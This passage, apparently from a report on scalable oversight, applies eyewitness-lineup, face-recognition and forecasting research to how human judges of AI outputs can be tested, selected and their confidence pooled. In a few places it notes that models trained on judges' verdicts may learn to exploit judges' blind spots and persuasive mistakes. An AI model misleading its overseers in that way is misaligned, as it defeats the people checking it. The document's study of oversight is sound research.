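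Colloff and colleagues add that highly confident identifications seem about equally trustworthy in both formats. Simultaneous lineups typically produce more of them, so a study that measured only the accuracy of confident witnesses would miss the difference.

One explanation for the advantage is that comparing faces shows witnesses which features to attend to. If all six men in a lineup have short dark hair, the witness can ignore hair and concentrate on the eyes or the jaw.

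Another explanation is statistical. A witness with a strong memory will find all the faces fairly familiar, because the fillers resemble the culprit too, and a witness with a weak memory will find none of them familiar. Judging how far one face stands out from the rest removes this shared variation. Colloff and colleagues use the formula

d′ = (μ_guilty − μ_innocent) ÷ σ

where each μ is the average strength of the match to memory and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the variation shared by the whole lineup and the variation particular to each face both have a variance of 1. Then σ is √2, or 1.41, when the witness judges a face alone. If guilty suspects match better by 1.41 on average, d′ is 1. Subtracting the average of five fillers cancels the shared part and leaves a variance of 1 + 1/5, so σ falls to 1.10 and d′ rises to about 1.29. If the faces shared no variation, the subtraction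 would only add noise, and d′ would fall by about 9%.

Comparison should therefore help judges most when the outputs have a lot in common, as two answers to the same difficult question do. Showing those answers side by side also draws judges' attention to the points on which they disagree. Judges gain less from seeing six programs together if the programs do different jobs.

Comparing answers side by side also carries risks. Judges can easily overlook a mistake that both answers share, because the answers don't differ on that point. The most obvious difference may be length or style rather than accuracy. A poor alternative may also make a wrong answer look better than it is, just as lineup fillers who look nothing like the culprit make witnesses more confident when they identify the wrong person.

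In a compromise developed by Brewer and colleagues, witnesses rate how likely each face is to be the culprit's, and the police or the court make the decision. They tested it on 1,669 adults and 273 children. When the suspect's rating was the highest and above 75%, the probability of guilt was about 80 or 90%.

Colloff and colleagues reanalysed those data to see whether a computer could make the comparison for the witness. Adding the average rating of the fillers raised the area under the ROC curve only from 0.651 to 0.663, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody had yet compared this procedure with an ordinary lineup in an ROC analysis, so it was still unknown whether witnesses do better when they compare the faces themselves.

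A developer could settle the question for AI outputs fairly easily by randomly assigning judges to see the same outputs either together or one at a time, then comparing the two groups' ROC curves.

### Reading time and the supply of fillers

A witness can look at six faces in seconds, but six programs or essays take six times as long to read as one. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes researching each question, so a set of six would have taken about two hours. The worked design requires judges to read 3,600 programs to test 600.

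Unlike the police, who usually get one lineup per witness, a developer can give judges programs one at a time and mix in some that are known to be sound. If judges read 600 tested programs and 600 sound ones, and accuse 12 of the sound ones, the estimated rate of false accusations is again 2%. This method requires two thirds less reading than lineups do, but the estimate is less precise, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.5%, because it is based on 12 mistakes instead of 60.

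Guyll and Madon proposed something similar for forensic laboratories in 2023. An intermediary would give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the real case and one with a known answer, without saying which was which. The examiner would judge each pair independently, so the known pair would not make the real one harder. Nobody had tested the idea when *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* appeared in 2025.

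Laboratories could also use lineups only for the second examiner, who verifies a match. In an experiment in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, this alone reduced incorrect matches. In the worked design, one judge could read the 600 tested programs one at a time, and a second judge could read a set of six for each of the 90 accused programs. Together they would read 1,140 programs instead of 3,600. The second judge would catch false accusations but not the bugs that the first judge missed.

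Realistic fillers may be hard to find. Even for graphs, it can be difficult to generate random plots that match the real one in irrelevant features, according to *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference* (2021). Clark et al. report that witnesses discriminate better when police choose fillers who resemble the suspect than when the fillers are chosen to fit the witness's description. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to match a tested program with sound programs of similar length, layout and difficulty, rather than with any program that meets the same general specification.

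### Planted errors and blinding in existing AI evaluations

Some AI evaluations already use parts of this approach. In consultancy experiments, researchers plant errors by assigning the AI system a wrong answer to defend in some sessions, and the judge doesn't know which ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers knew where these were, so they could measure how many of the bugs human reviewers and an AI critic found.

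Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, used blinding and a version of "none of these". Visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and learned the names only after voting. They could also vote for a tie or say both answers were bad. The site had no fillers, so it would not have detected a visitor who confidently preferred a wrong answer.

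## Whether skilled judges can be identified and selected

Fillers and blinding protect judges from some mistakes but don't give them the skill to find a bug. A developer, unlike the police, can test a hundred people and hire the best ten. Such testing is worthwhile only if people differ in skill and a test can detect the difference.

A judge may usually reach the right verdict, may be surer of right verdicts than of wrong ones, or may believe that he or she judges well. These three traits are easy to confuse. Self-belief is the easiest to measure, because the developer only has to ask, but it is useless for selecting judges unless the people who think they judge well really do.

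### Skill at recognising faces

Psychologists often measure skill with faces using the Cambridge Face Memory Test. People memorise six unfamiliar faces and then, in 72 increasingly difficult trials, try to pick them out from sets of three. Some people, called super-recognisers, do exceptionally well, while others can't recognise their own relatives. *Distinguishing Between Reliable and Unreliable Eyewitnesses* (Dodson, 2020) reports that high scorers tend to be more accurate witnesses. Most people recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, but this difference almost disappears among the strongest recognisers.

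Every trial in the Cambridge test contains a face the person has studied, whereas a lineup may not contain the culprit. In *The importance of decision bias for predicting eyewitness lineup choices*, Baldassari, Kantner and Lindsay therefore designed a test in which half the trials showed two new faces and people could reject both. They gave it to 402 people who also watched videos of crimes and saw lineups. People who often picked one of two new faces also tended to pick innocent people from lineups without the culprit, with an average correlation of 0.43. Skill at recognising the studied faces predicted correct identifications less well, with a correlation of 0.22.

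Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 18% of the variation in mistaken picks and 5% of the variation in correct ones. Neither score could show whether a particular witness was right. A weak predictor could still help a developer hire judges, because small differences in accuracy add up over thousands of verdicts.

A high rate of correct recognition can also mislead. Victoria University of Wellington's *Navigating life's Hall of Faces* describes a study of how well people recognised actors from *Game of Thrones*. The participant who recognised the most actors, about 80%, also claimed to recognise about half of the strangers. Somebody who recognised 50% of the actors and 20% of the strangers would have the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.84). Similarly, a developer who tested judges only on flawed programs would favour people who call everything flawed.

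### Skill and confident mistakes

In 2019 Grabman, Dodson and two colleagues tested whether confidence is a better guide to accuracy in people who are good at recognising faces. Participants studied photographs, tried to find the same people in lineups that used different photographs, and then took the Cambridge test. Identifications made with 100% confidence were correct about 90% of the time among people with slightly above-average scores, and nearly 60% of the time among those with slightly below-average scores. The weakest recognisers were not much more accurate when completely confident than when they had no confidence.

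These figures appear to count any wrong face as an error, so they cannot be compared directly with the 97% that Wixted and Wells found for suspect identifications. They still suggest that an average for all confident witnesses can hide large differences between them.

Signal detection theory offers a partial explanation. Suppose two people say they are certain whenever a face's match to memory is at least two standard deviations above the average for an innocent face. Both will say so for 2.3% of innocent faces. If one person has a d′ of 2, he will also say so for 50% of guilty faces, so 96% of his confident identifications will be right when guilty and innocent faces are equally common. If the other has a d′ of 1, she will say so for only 16% of guilty faces, and 87% of her confident identifications will be right. To match his 96%, she would need a threshold so high that only about 1% of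 guilty faces passed it.

Witnesses may report less confidence when they had a poor view, but people who have always been bad at recognising faces may not know that they need a stricter threshold than others.

Grabman (2019), in *Investigating the Reliability of Those Who Provide (and Those Who Interpret)*, also found more confident errors among weaker recognisers outside a controlled experiment, when people tried to recognise *Game of Thrones* actors. *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features* cites several other studies in which confidence was more informative in stronger recognisers. However, its own participants, who compared photographs of masked faces, showed no relationship between confidence and accuracy.

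In the New Zealand study, by contrast, some participants were extremely confident and others hesitant, but this difference did not predict how well they did. The two findings are compatible because Grabman examined whether confident identifications were more accurate within groups of similar ability, while the New Zealand study compared generally confident people with generally hesitant ones.

Very skilled people can still be too sure of themselves. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared super-recognisers with forensic examiners, who match photographs of faces for a living. Examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. In both groups, more confident people tended to be more accurate, but other research has found that super-recognisers make more high-confidence errors than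 examiners. A developer who wants to rely on confidence ratings therefore can't select judges on accuracy alone.

Dodson also recommends that police record how long a witness takes to choose. In the 2019 experiment, the most confident identifications were nearly 95% accurate when people made them within a few seconds, but only about 75% accurate when they took around ten seconds. This link between speed and accuracy probably doesn't hold for judges of debates. People can recognize a familiar face at once, but they need time to check an argument. A third of the mistakes in the debates run by Michael and colleagues came from judges who stopped too early.

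### What people believe about their own ability

Schaper, Menne and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitnesses' General Metamemory Beliefs Do Not Predict Culprit-Presence Detection*, tested whether police could identify good witnesses by asking them how good their memory is. In two experiments, with 1,627 and 1,467 people, participants watched a video in which four football fans attacked a fan of another team, and then saw four lineups, two of which contained one of the attackers. Some participants also answered questionnaires about their memory, before the video in one experiment and after it in the other. The questionnaires included items such as "Compared to other people, I think I would be a much worse eyewitness".

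A witness can pick the culprit by luck, so Schaper and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. For a lineup of six that contains the culprit,

probability of picking the culprit = d + (1 − d)b + (1 − d)(1 − b)g ÷ 6

Here d is the probability that the witness detects the culprit. If detection fails, b is the probability that the witness picks the suspect because the suspect's photograph stands out, and g is the probability that a witness not swayed by the photograph guesses. For a typical person in one group, the estimates were d = 0.29, b = 0.05 and g = 0.41. Together they give a 37% chance of picking the culprit, of which eight percentage points come from luck or an unfair lineup.

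The questionnaires had seven scales, so the two experiments provided 14 tests of whether beliefs predicted d. Thirteen favoured no relationship, by factors of 5 to 24, and the other was inconclusive.

However, each person saw only two lineups with a culprit, which gives very little information about anyone's ability. Schaper and colleagues therefore also compared the higher-scoring half of participants on each scale with the lower-scoring half. They again found no clear differences, but the margins of error were about ten percentage points either way. The experiments are good evidence against a strong relationship but can't exclude a weak one.

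An earlier study by Saraiva et al. found that people who were dissatisfied with their memory for faces were somewhat less accurate when they picked someone. But only two of its 28 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Schaper and colleagues distinguish these general beliefs from confidence in a particular choice. People can judge how sure they are of one face by comparing it with other faces they remember, but to judge whether their memory is better than average, they have to know how well other people remember, which they rarely find out. Judges of AI outputs have the same difficulty, since they seldom learn how many errors a colleague would have caught. Until someone tests whether self-assessment works better for these judges, developers have little reason to select them by asking how good they are.

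### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

The strongest case for selection comes from people who compare photographs of faces. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues gave the same difficult test to five groups of people and four algorithms. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (University of New South Wales, 2018) describes three of the groups: forensic examiners, who wrote reports for courts; reviewers, who made quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications; and super-recognisers, who relied on natural ability. The other two groups were fingerprint examiners and students.

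The face examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were all more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and students. But individual scores varied widely, so a person's own score is probably a better basis for selection than their job title.

The algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017. The newer ones did better, and the newest scored above the median examiner. Because the algorithms are old, these results don't show how people compare with face-recognition software today. The differences between groups of people are less likely to have changed.

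Like fingerprint matching, the test is closer to AI oversight than a police lineup is, because only eyewitnesses have to rely on memory (Jeckeln, Mamassian and O'Toole, 2022, *Confidence judgments are associated with face identification accuracy*). But the experiment could not separate the effects of selection from those of training, because the examiners had extensive professional practice.

Later comparisons suggest that talent and training can produce similar accuracy. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on one matching test, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students. On a harder test, the scores were 76%, 69% and 46%. The differences between super-recognisers and examiners were not statistically significant, but with so few super-recognisers, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

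### How a police force selected super-recognisers

Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, followed a selection process from beginning to end. About 1,600 employees of the New South Wales Police Force completed three online tests of face memory and face matching. The researchers invited the 54 people whose average score was more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm to take further tests in a laboratory, and 38 took part.

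As a group, the 38 did much better than students. But 12 of them (32%) no longer reached the original standard on either the memory tests or the matching tests. Ten reached it on both, 14 on matching only and two on memory only. The standard was high, though, and all but two of the 38 still scored above the student average.

A stricter rule, which required people to score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every online test rather than on average, worked better. Only 15 people met it, and 11 of them came to the laboratory. These 11 averaged one to eight percentage points higher than the full 38, depending on the test. Even so, nobody got a perfect score on the hardest matching tests.

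With two seconds to compare two faces, super-recognisers beat examiners, but with 30 seconds the two groups did about equally well. A developer who screened candidates with a short timed test could therefore reject people who would do well at the slower work of checking an AI system's reasoning.

Dunn and colleagues also tested how far the skill carried over to other tasks:

| Task | Super-recognisers' advantage over students |
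| --- | --- |
| Matching faces | 23 percentage points |
| Matching people from their bodies, with the face hidden | 13 points |
| Remembering and matching houses | About 13 points |
| Remembering which scene a face had appeared in | About 1 point, not statistically significant |

Skill with faces carried over partly to other visual tasks, but not to remembering where a face had appeared. If judging AI outputs is similar, someone good at finding bugs in programs may be only a little better than average at finding gaps in a legal argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats whether judging skill carries over as a crucial question for the debate method, because developers want to use judges on new questions that nobody has been able to test them on. Irving and Askell thought that skill at evaluating arguments might carry over between subjects even though subject knowledge often doesn't.

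### Whether judges of AI outputs differ enough

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, where people checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, seems discouraging at first. The standard deviation of participants' accuracy was only 0.04 without the list of things to look up and 0.06 with it. If everyone had been equally able, with a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck would have produced a standard deviation of

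√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 48) = 0.063

Luck produces less variation in accuracy when some questions are easier than others. Suppose every participant had a 90% chance on each of the 36 questions that GPT-4 got right and a 26% chance on each of the 12 it got wrong. Average accuracy would still be 74%, but the standard deviation from luck would fall to 0.049. The observed standard deviation of 0.06 would then be consistent with real differences between participants with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

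The participants may still have differed in skill. Anyone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored exactly 75% regardless of ability, so widespread deference would hide differences in skill.

The ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer varied much more in their scores, with a standard deviation of 0.12, about twice what luck would produce. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. This is only a hint that skill matters more when judges can't defer to an AI, because the group was small and not randomly assigned, and some of the ten may just have worked harder.

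Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 72 records of the two best performers' research. The trained model produced similar research for new questions, but GPT-4o answered no more accurately with this research than when asked directly.

The team's statistical model of the main experiment estimated how much people and questions affected the log odds that participants gave to the right answer, combining their first and last estimates. The standard deviation was 0.29 for people and 0.85 for questions. If an average participant gave the right answer a probability of 75%, a participant one standard deviation above average would give it 80%, and one a standard deviation below would give it 69%. For questions, the corresponding figures are 88% and 56%. Choosing easier questions would therefore have helped more than choosing better people, although a developer can't avoid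 hard questions if those are the ones that need oversight.

The 0.29 also reflects confidence as well as skill. Two people can choose the same answers while one assigns them a probability of 70% and the other 95%. If they are usually right, the more confident person will give the right answers higher log odds on average.

These results come from a narrow range of judges. Most participants lacked professional experience in the subjects, and all had already passed a small version of the task. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference, but the study was not designed to compare experts with lay people. The study suggests that selecting among non-experts may gain little when the questions are very hard and judges can see an AI's answer, but it can't show what a developer would gain by hiring surgeons to judge questions about surgery.

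Some other results suggest that judges really differ in skill. In the team's preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, people who were better with numbers were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), although each person answered only four questions. In the consultancies that Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied, some judges resisted arguments for the wrong answer much better than others.

### A selection test for judges

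A selection test for judges could be structured like the police study, though nobody appears to have tried this version. Candidates would judge AI outputs of known quality, ranging from fairly easy to very hard to judge. About half of the outputs should be wrong, so that a candidate who always trusts the AI system scores no better than chance. The subject matter, time limit and available help should match the real work.

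Each candidate would receive separate scores for discrimination and calibration, plus an M-ratio, which measures how well the candidate's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

The number of questions determines how much luck affects the result. Let σ be the standard deviation of candidates' true accuracy, p their average accuracy and n the number of questions. Then

reliability = σ² ÷ (σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

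real advantage of the people selected = reliability × their apparent advantage

Suppose candidates' average accuracy is 74% and their true accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer selects the top tenth, the expected results are:

| Questions per candidate | Apparent advantage over the average candidate | Real advantage | Time at 20 minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
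| 48 | 14 points | 5 points | 16 hours |
| 200 | 10 points | 7 points | 67 hours |
| 400 | 10 points | 8 points | 133 hours |

With 48 questions, nearly two thirds of the apparent advantage is luck. The developer would discover this when the new judges did much worse at work than on the test, as some of the Australian police officers did in the laboratory.

A second test on new questions helps remove the luck. *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability* makes the same point about super-recognisers, noting that repeated high scores limit the influence of chance. With 100 candidates, a developer could give everyone 48 questions and then give the best 30 another 152. That would take 9,360 answers, compared with 20,000 if everyone answered 200. The second set of scores would fairly measure how good the 30 are as a group. Picking the best ten by those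 scores would again favour lucky candidates, but less than before.

Calibration takes longer to measure because only some verdicts carry high confidence. Suppose a candidate answers 200 questions, gives at least 90% confidence on 40 of them, and is right on 34 of the 40. The observed accuracy is 85%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 71% and 93%, so the candidate might be seriously overconfident or well calibrated.

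Writing enough questions with known answers may be the hardest part. Irving and Askell suggested that developers could instead compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, recognised experts, or people who had more time to think. Comparison with other judges is the easiest, but it would penalise a candidate who saw a mistake that everyone else missed.

### Forecasting tournaments as a precedent

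Forecasting tournaments have already identified skilled predictors of world events in a similar way. Participants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs, whom it called superforecasters, did much better than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell proposed a similar search for "superjudges".

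Forecasting research gives some reason to think that skilled judges can be identified and selected. Superforecasters stayed accurate for years, so their early scores were not just luck. Their success came from particular methods and ways of thinking, and it improved with practice and teamwork. The research also gives reason not to rely on credentials, because expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

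The forecasting precedent is weaker for scalable oversight because developers most need judges for questions whose answers nobody can check. Every forecasting question eventually gets an answer, so organisers can keep checking whether their best forecasters are still accurate. A model trained on judges' verdicts may also learn which mistakes those judges overlook. Forecasters don't face this problem because world events don't adapt to their mistakes.

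### Training instead of selection

Brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate, and they still benefited one or two years later. Developers might therefore do better to train all their judges than to look for a talented few. Irving and Askell suggested practice, peer review, expert panels and formal training in mapping arguments, among other methods, but did not know which would work best.

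Experience alone may not make someone a skilled judge. Dunn and colleagues cite research in which bank tellers, passport officers and police officers were no better than students at matching faces. Fingerprint experts improve with training and experience, but people's ability before training also predicts their later accuracy. If the same is true of judges, a developer would gain most by selecting promising people and training them.

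It is less clear whether training would make judges' confidence better match their accuracy. Dunn and colleagues don't know whether it would reduce super-recognisers' confident errors. The fingerprint-matching students described earlier did not become better calibrated after learning of their mistakes. A developer should therefore retest judges after training rather than assume it worked.

### Objections to a small group of selected judges

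The skills that help a judge may stop working as models improve. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations from their preliminary experiment in which people reached the right answer although GPT-3.5 had originally got the question wrong. In 20, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time. Another 12 involved accidents, guesses, prior knowledge or outside help. In the remaining 40, people got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself, combined what it told them to work out the answer, or did both.

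Finding contradictions is a skill, but it works only on a model that contradicts itself. A more capable model might be wrong but consistent. Selecting judges with today's models could therefore favour people whose methods will soon be useless, and training a model on those judges' verdicts could make their methods useless sooner. The developer would have to retest judges on each new model's mistakes and replace those who no longer noticed them.

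The other objection is that a small selected group may share blind spots. Suppose one person in 20 has the background to notice a certain kind of error. A random group of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one such person, but a random group of five has only a 23% chance. If the selection test never includes that kind of error, choosing the best scorers won't improve those odds, and could make them worse if the test favours people with similar backgrounds.

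High agreement among selected judges doesn't prove that they are skilled. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. Agreement may come from sound shared methods, but people with the same training can also make the same mistakes.

Judges of AI outputs often have to decide what is fair, helpful or harmful as well as what is true. If a selection test includes questions about values, whoever writes it has to decide which answers count as correct, and candidates who share the writer's values will score higher. Irving and Askell warned that any filter needs careful scrutiny for this kind of bias. Even a test limited to factual questions might favour some groups over others. For example, a test made up of the COVID-19 claims that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues used would probably select mostly people with mainstream views. That may be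 reasonable for checking medical facts, but it would be a poor way to choose who decides how an AI system should weigh public health against personal freedom.

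## Weighting and pooling judgments by confidence

Even well-chosen judges will sometimes disagree, and a developer then has to decide whose verdict counts. AISI asks in its agenda whether judges' stated confidence could help. A developer could give less weight to the choices a judge was unsure about, or to all the choices of a judge whose confidence is poorly calibrated. The developer could also pool the confidence-weighted verdicts of several judges, perhaps after letting them discuss the case. Confidence might also show which cases need a person and which can be left to an AI rater, a model that grades other models' outputs.

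### The log-odds rule

Suppose several judges choose between answers X and Y, which are equally likely to be right before anyone looks at them. Each judge has a known probability p of being right, and the judges make their mistakes independently. A judge is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to pick X if X is right as if Y is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds from independent judges multiply:

odds on X = product of p/(1 − p) for judges who picked X ÷ product of p/(1 − p) for judges who picked Y

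Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each verdict gets the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. At 100% it is infinite, so a single judge who claimed to be certain would outvote everyone else unless the developer set a maximum.

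Suppose one judge who is right 90% of the time picks X, and two who are right 60% of the time pick Y. A majority vote would choose Y. The log-odds rule would choose X, which has a total weight of 2.20 against 0.81 for Y. The odds on X are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so X has an 80% chance of being right.

Now suppose the two judges who picked Y say they are 95% sure, although they are still right only 60% of the time. A developer who believes them will calculate the odds on Y as 19 × 19 ÷ 9, or about 40 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. The true probability is still 20%. A majority vote would also have chosen Y, but it would not have made Y look nearly certain.

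The p in the formula therefore has to be the measured accuracy of verdicts given at that confidence level, which may differ greatly from the percentage the judge states.

### Confidence-weighted training signals

The same logarithm appears when a developer uses confidence in training. The model that learns to predict people's preferences usually gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

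Normally, training treats every choice as certain. A developer could instead train the model to predict the judge's stated confidence. If the judge prefers A with 60% confidence, training moves the difference between the model's scores for A and B towards ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. At 95% confidence the target is 2.94, about seven times as large. An overconfident judge would therefore teach the model that A is far better than B when the evidence supports only a slight preference.

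A simpler method keeps the target unchanged but gives hesitant choices less weight in training. Both methods would shift training towards questions that judges find easy, because judges hesitate most over hard ones. That may remove noise, but it also removes some of the information about the questions that most need oversight.

The bigger danger is that persuasion gives wrong choices more weight. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' confidence ratings rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, but their accuracy did not improve. If a developer treated those ratings as probabilities, the rise would give a judge's verdict about 3.5 times as much weight. Training would then reward the most convincing mistakes most, which could make models misleading even faster than in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

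AISI's suggestion to give less weight to poorly calibrated judges also needs care. A judge who always reports 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time is poorly calibrated but very useful. The developer should adjust that judge's confidence upward and give the verdicts more weight.

### Judges who read the same argument

Pooling can work very well when judges make independent mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent judges will be right about 98% of the time. Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. In the early twentieth century, Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight from a livestock fair and found that their average was closer than the winning guess. Visitors had written their guesses privately. But people often can't form opinions so independently, as Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *What failure in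 collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*.

Judges who read the same AI-written argument make correlated mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 10% of arguments are misleading, and each judge is right 90% of the time on ordinary arguments but only 20% of the time on misleading ones. Each judge's overall accuracy is then 83%. If five judges agree, the log-odds rule implies that they are wrong about once in 2,800 cases. They are actually wrong about once in 17, because nearly all unanimous mistakes come from misleading arguments. Adding judges who read the same argument would therefore help much less than the rule predicts.

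Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) found signs of this problem. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. Three people normally rated each item, and their most common answer became the group's verdict. Without help, groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. Groups whose members saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, were right on only 20.6% of those items. On the items that Sonnet got right, groups with this help did 7.3 percentage points better than groups without it.

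Help from the model thus made people's mistakes more like its own, and so presumably more like each other's. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the result. The result still gives developers a reason to have some judges work without the AI's answer. Giving each judge a separately written argument might also help, though a model's arguments may all mislead judges in the same way.

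### Pairs who share their confidence

AISI proposes borrowing methods from *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). In that study, pairs of people saw two successive displays of six striped patches, each lasting 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast, and each person privately chose which display it was. When partners disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

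Pairs whose members saw about equally well on this task did better than their better member. This gain depended on partners communicating more than their choices in each case. It remained when the experimenters withheld the right answers, but disappeared when partners received the right answers and could share only their choices.

The results fitted a model in which the partners share only their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to differences in contrast, the model predicts

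sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better person alone. The pair outperforms its stronger member only when the weaker member has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

The loss occurs because confidence in this model combines how large the difference looked with how clearly the person saw it. A partner who hears only "fairly sure" can't separate the two, so they give too much weight to the person who saw less clearly. When the experimenters secretly made one person's display harder to see, pairs no longer reliably beat their better member.

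In the 2012 experiments, one partner in each pair always had the degraded display, and both partners learned after every trial who had been right. Pairs who talked still did worse than their better member, while pairs who could only see each other's confidence on a five-step scale did not. But when both partners had equally clear displays, talking produced the best results, and adding the confidence ratings to the conversation made the results worse.

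The difficulty seems to be that people treat their partners as equals. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, calls this the equality bias and adds that group members tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability. A developer who knows from earlier tests that judges differ greatly in skill should therefore collect their ratings separately and weight them centrally. It is uncertain whether this works for long arguments, because judges who talk to each other can point out missed evidence, while the people in these experiments had only a brief impression to share.

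A simpler method takes the answer of whichever person is more confident. According to the blog MindBlog (2012), Koriat found that this gave the best results on a two-alternative task, without any discussion. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) describes another of his findings, that confidence tracked how likely people were to repeat their answer rather than whether it was correct. So on a question that misleads most people in the same way, the most confident judge may be the most consistently wrong.

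### Choosing between a person and an AI rater

The clearest success for confidence-based routing comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and an AI rater checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with its most common verdict.

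The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of those who rated each sentence. The researchers used only the AI's confidence to choose between verdicts, keeping the AI's when its confidence was above 62% and using the people's majority vote otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences to people, who got 71.3% of them right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

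The researchers chose the 62% threshold because its results were among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. Under this routing, more than half of the AI's mistakes also never reached a person. The published percentages imply that about 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold.

The team then tested whether AI help could improve the people's share of the work. Separate groups saw different parts of the AI rater's output:

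- Search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, so the help did no detectable harm.
- Showing the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. They did better when it was right, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.
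- Two opposing sets of arguments, similar to a one-round debate, neither helped nor misled people to a detectable extent.

The combined system reached 91.3% when it used a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence. Some of that gain may reflect practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

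Two later studies used people's confidence as well as the AI's, on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined the verdicts of more than 420 people with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues tried several routing rules in 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help.

| Study | Confidence used | AI alone | People's pooled verdict | Combined |
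| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | AI's | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | Both | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | AI's or both | 65.3% (Sonnet) | 62.5% | On average 0.3 points below the better source |

Results in the study by Xu and colleagues had little room for improvement, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. On deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

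Shi and colleagues had more to gain from choosing between human and Sonnet answers. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect choice between the two would have been right 78.0% of the time. But confidence did not identify those items well enough. A right answer from Sonnet carried more confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%. Recalibrating the confidence percentages brought them closer to actual accuracy on average but did not reliably make them better for finding mistakes.

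One form of help in that study also resembled confidence inflation. Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers for people to review. People who got this help reported higher confidence, so the routing rule chose their answers more often. The combined system was 0.5 points less accurate than when people worked unaided, though a difference that small could be chance.

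### Reading another person's confidence

All of these systems require a formula or a partner to interpret someone else's confidence. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same words, or even the same number, can mean different things when different people use them. In *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025), mock jurors did not distinguish between witnesses who expressed low and medium confidence in words, and warnings did not change their judgments.

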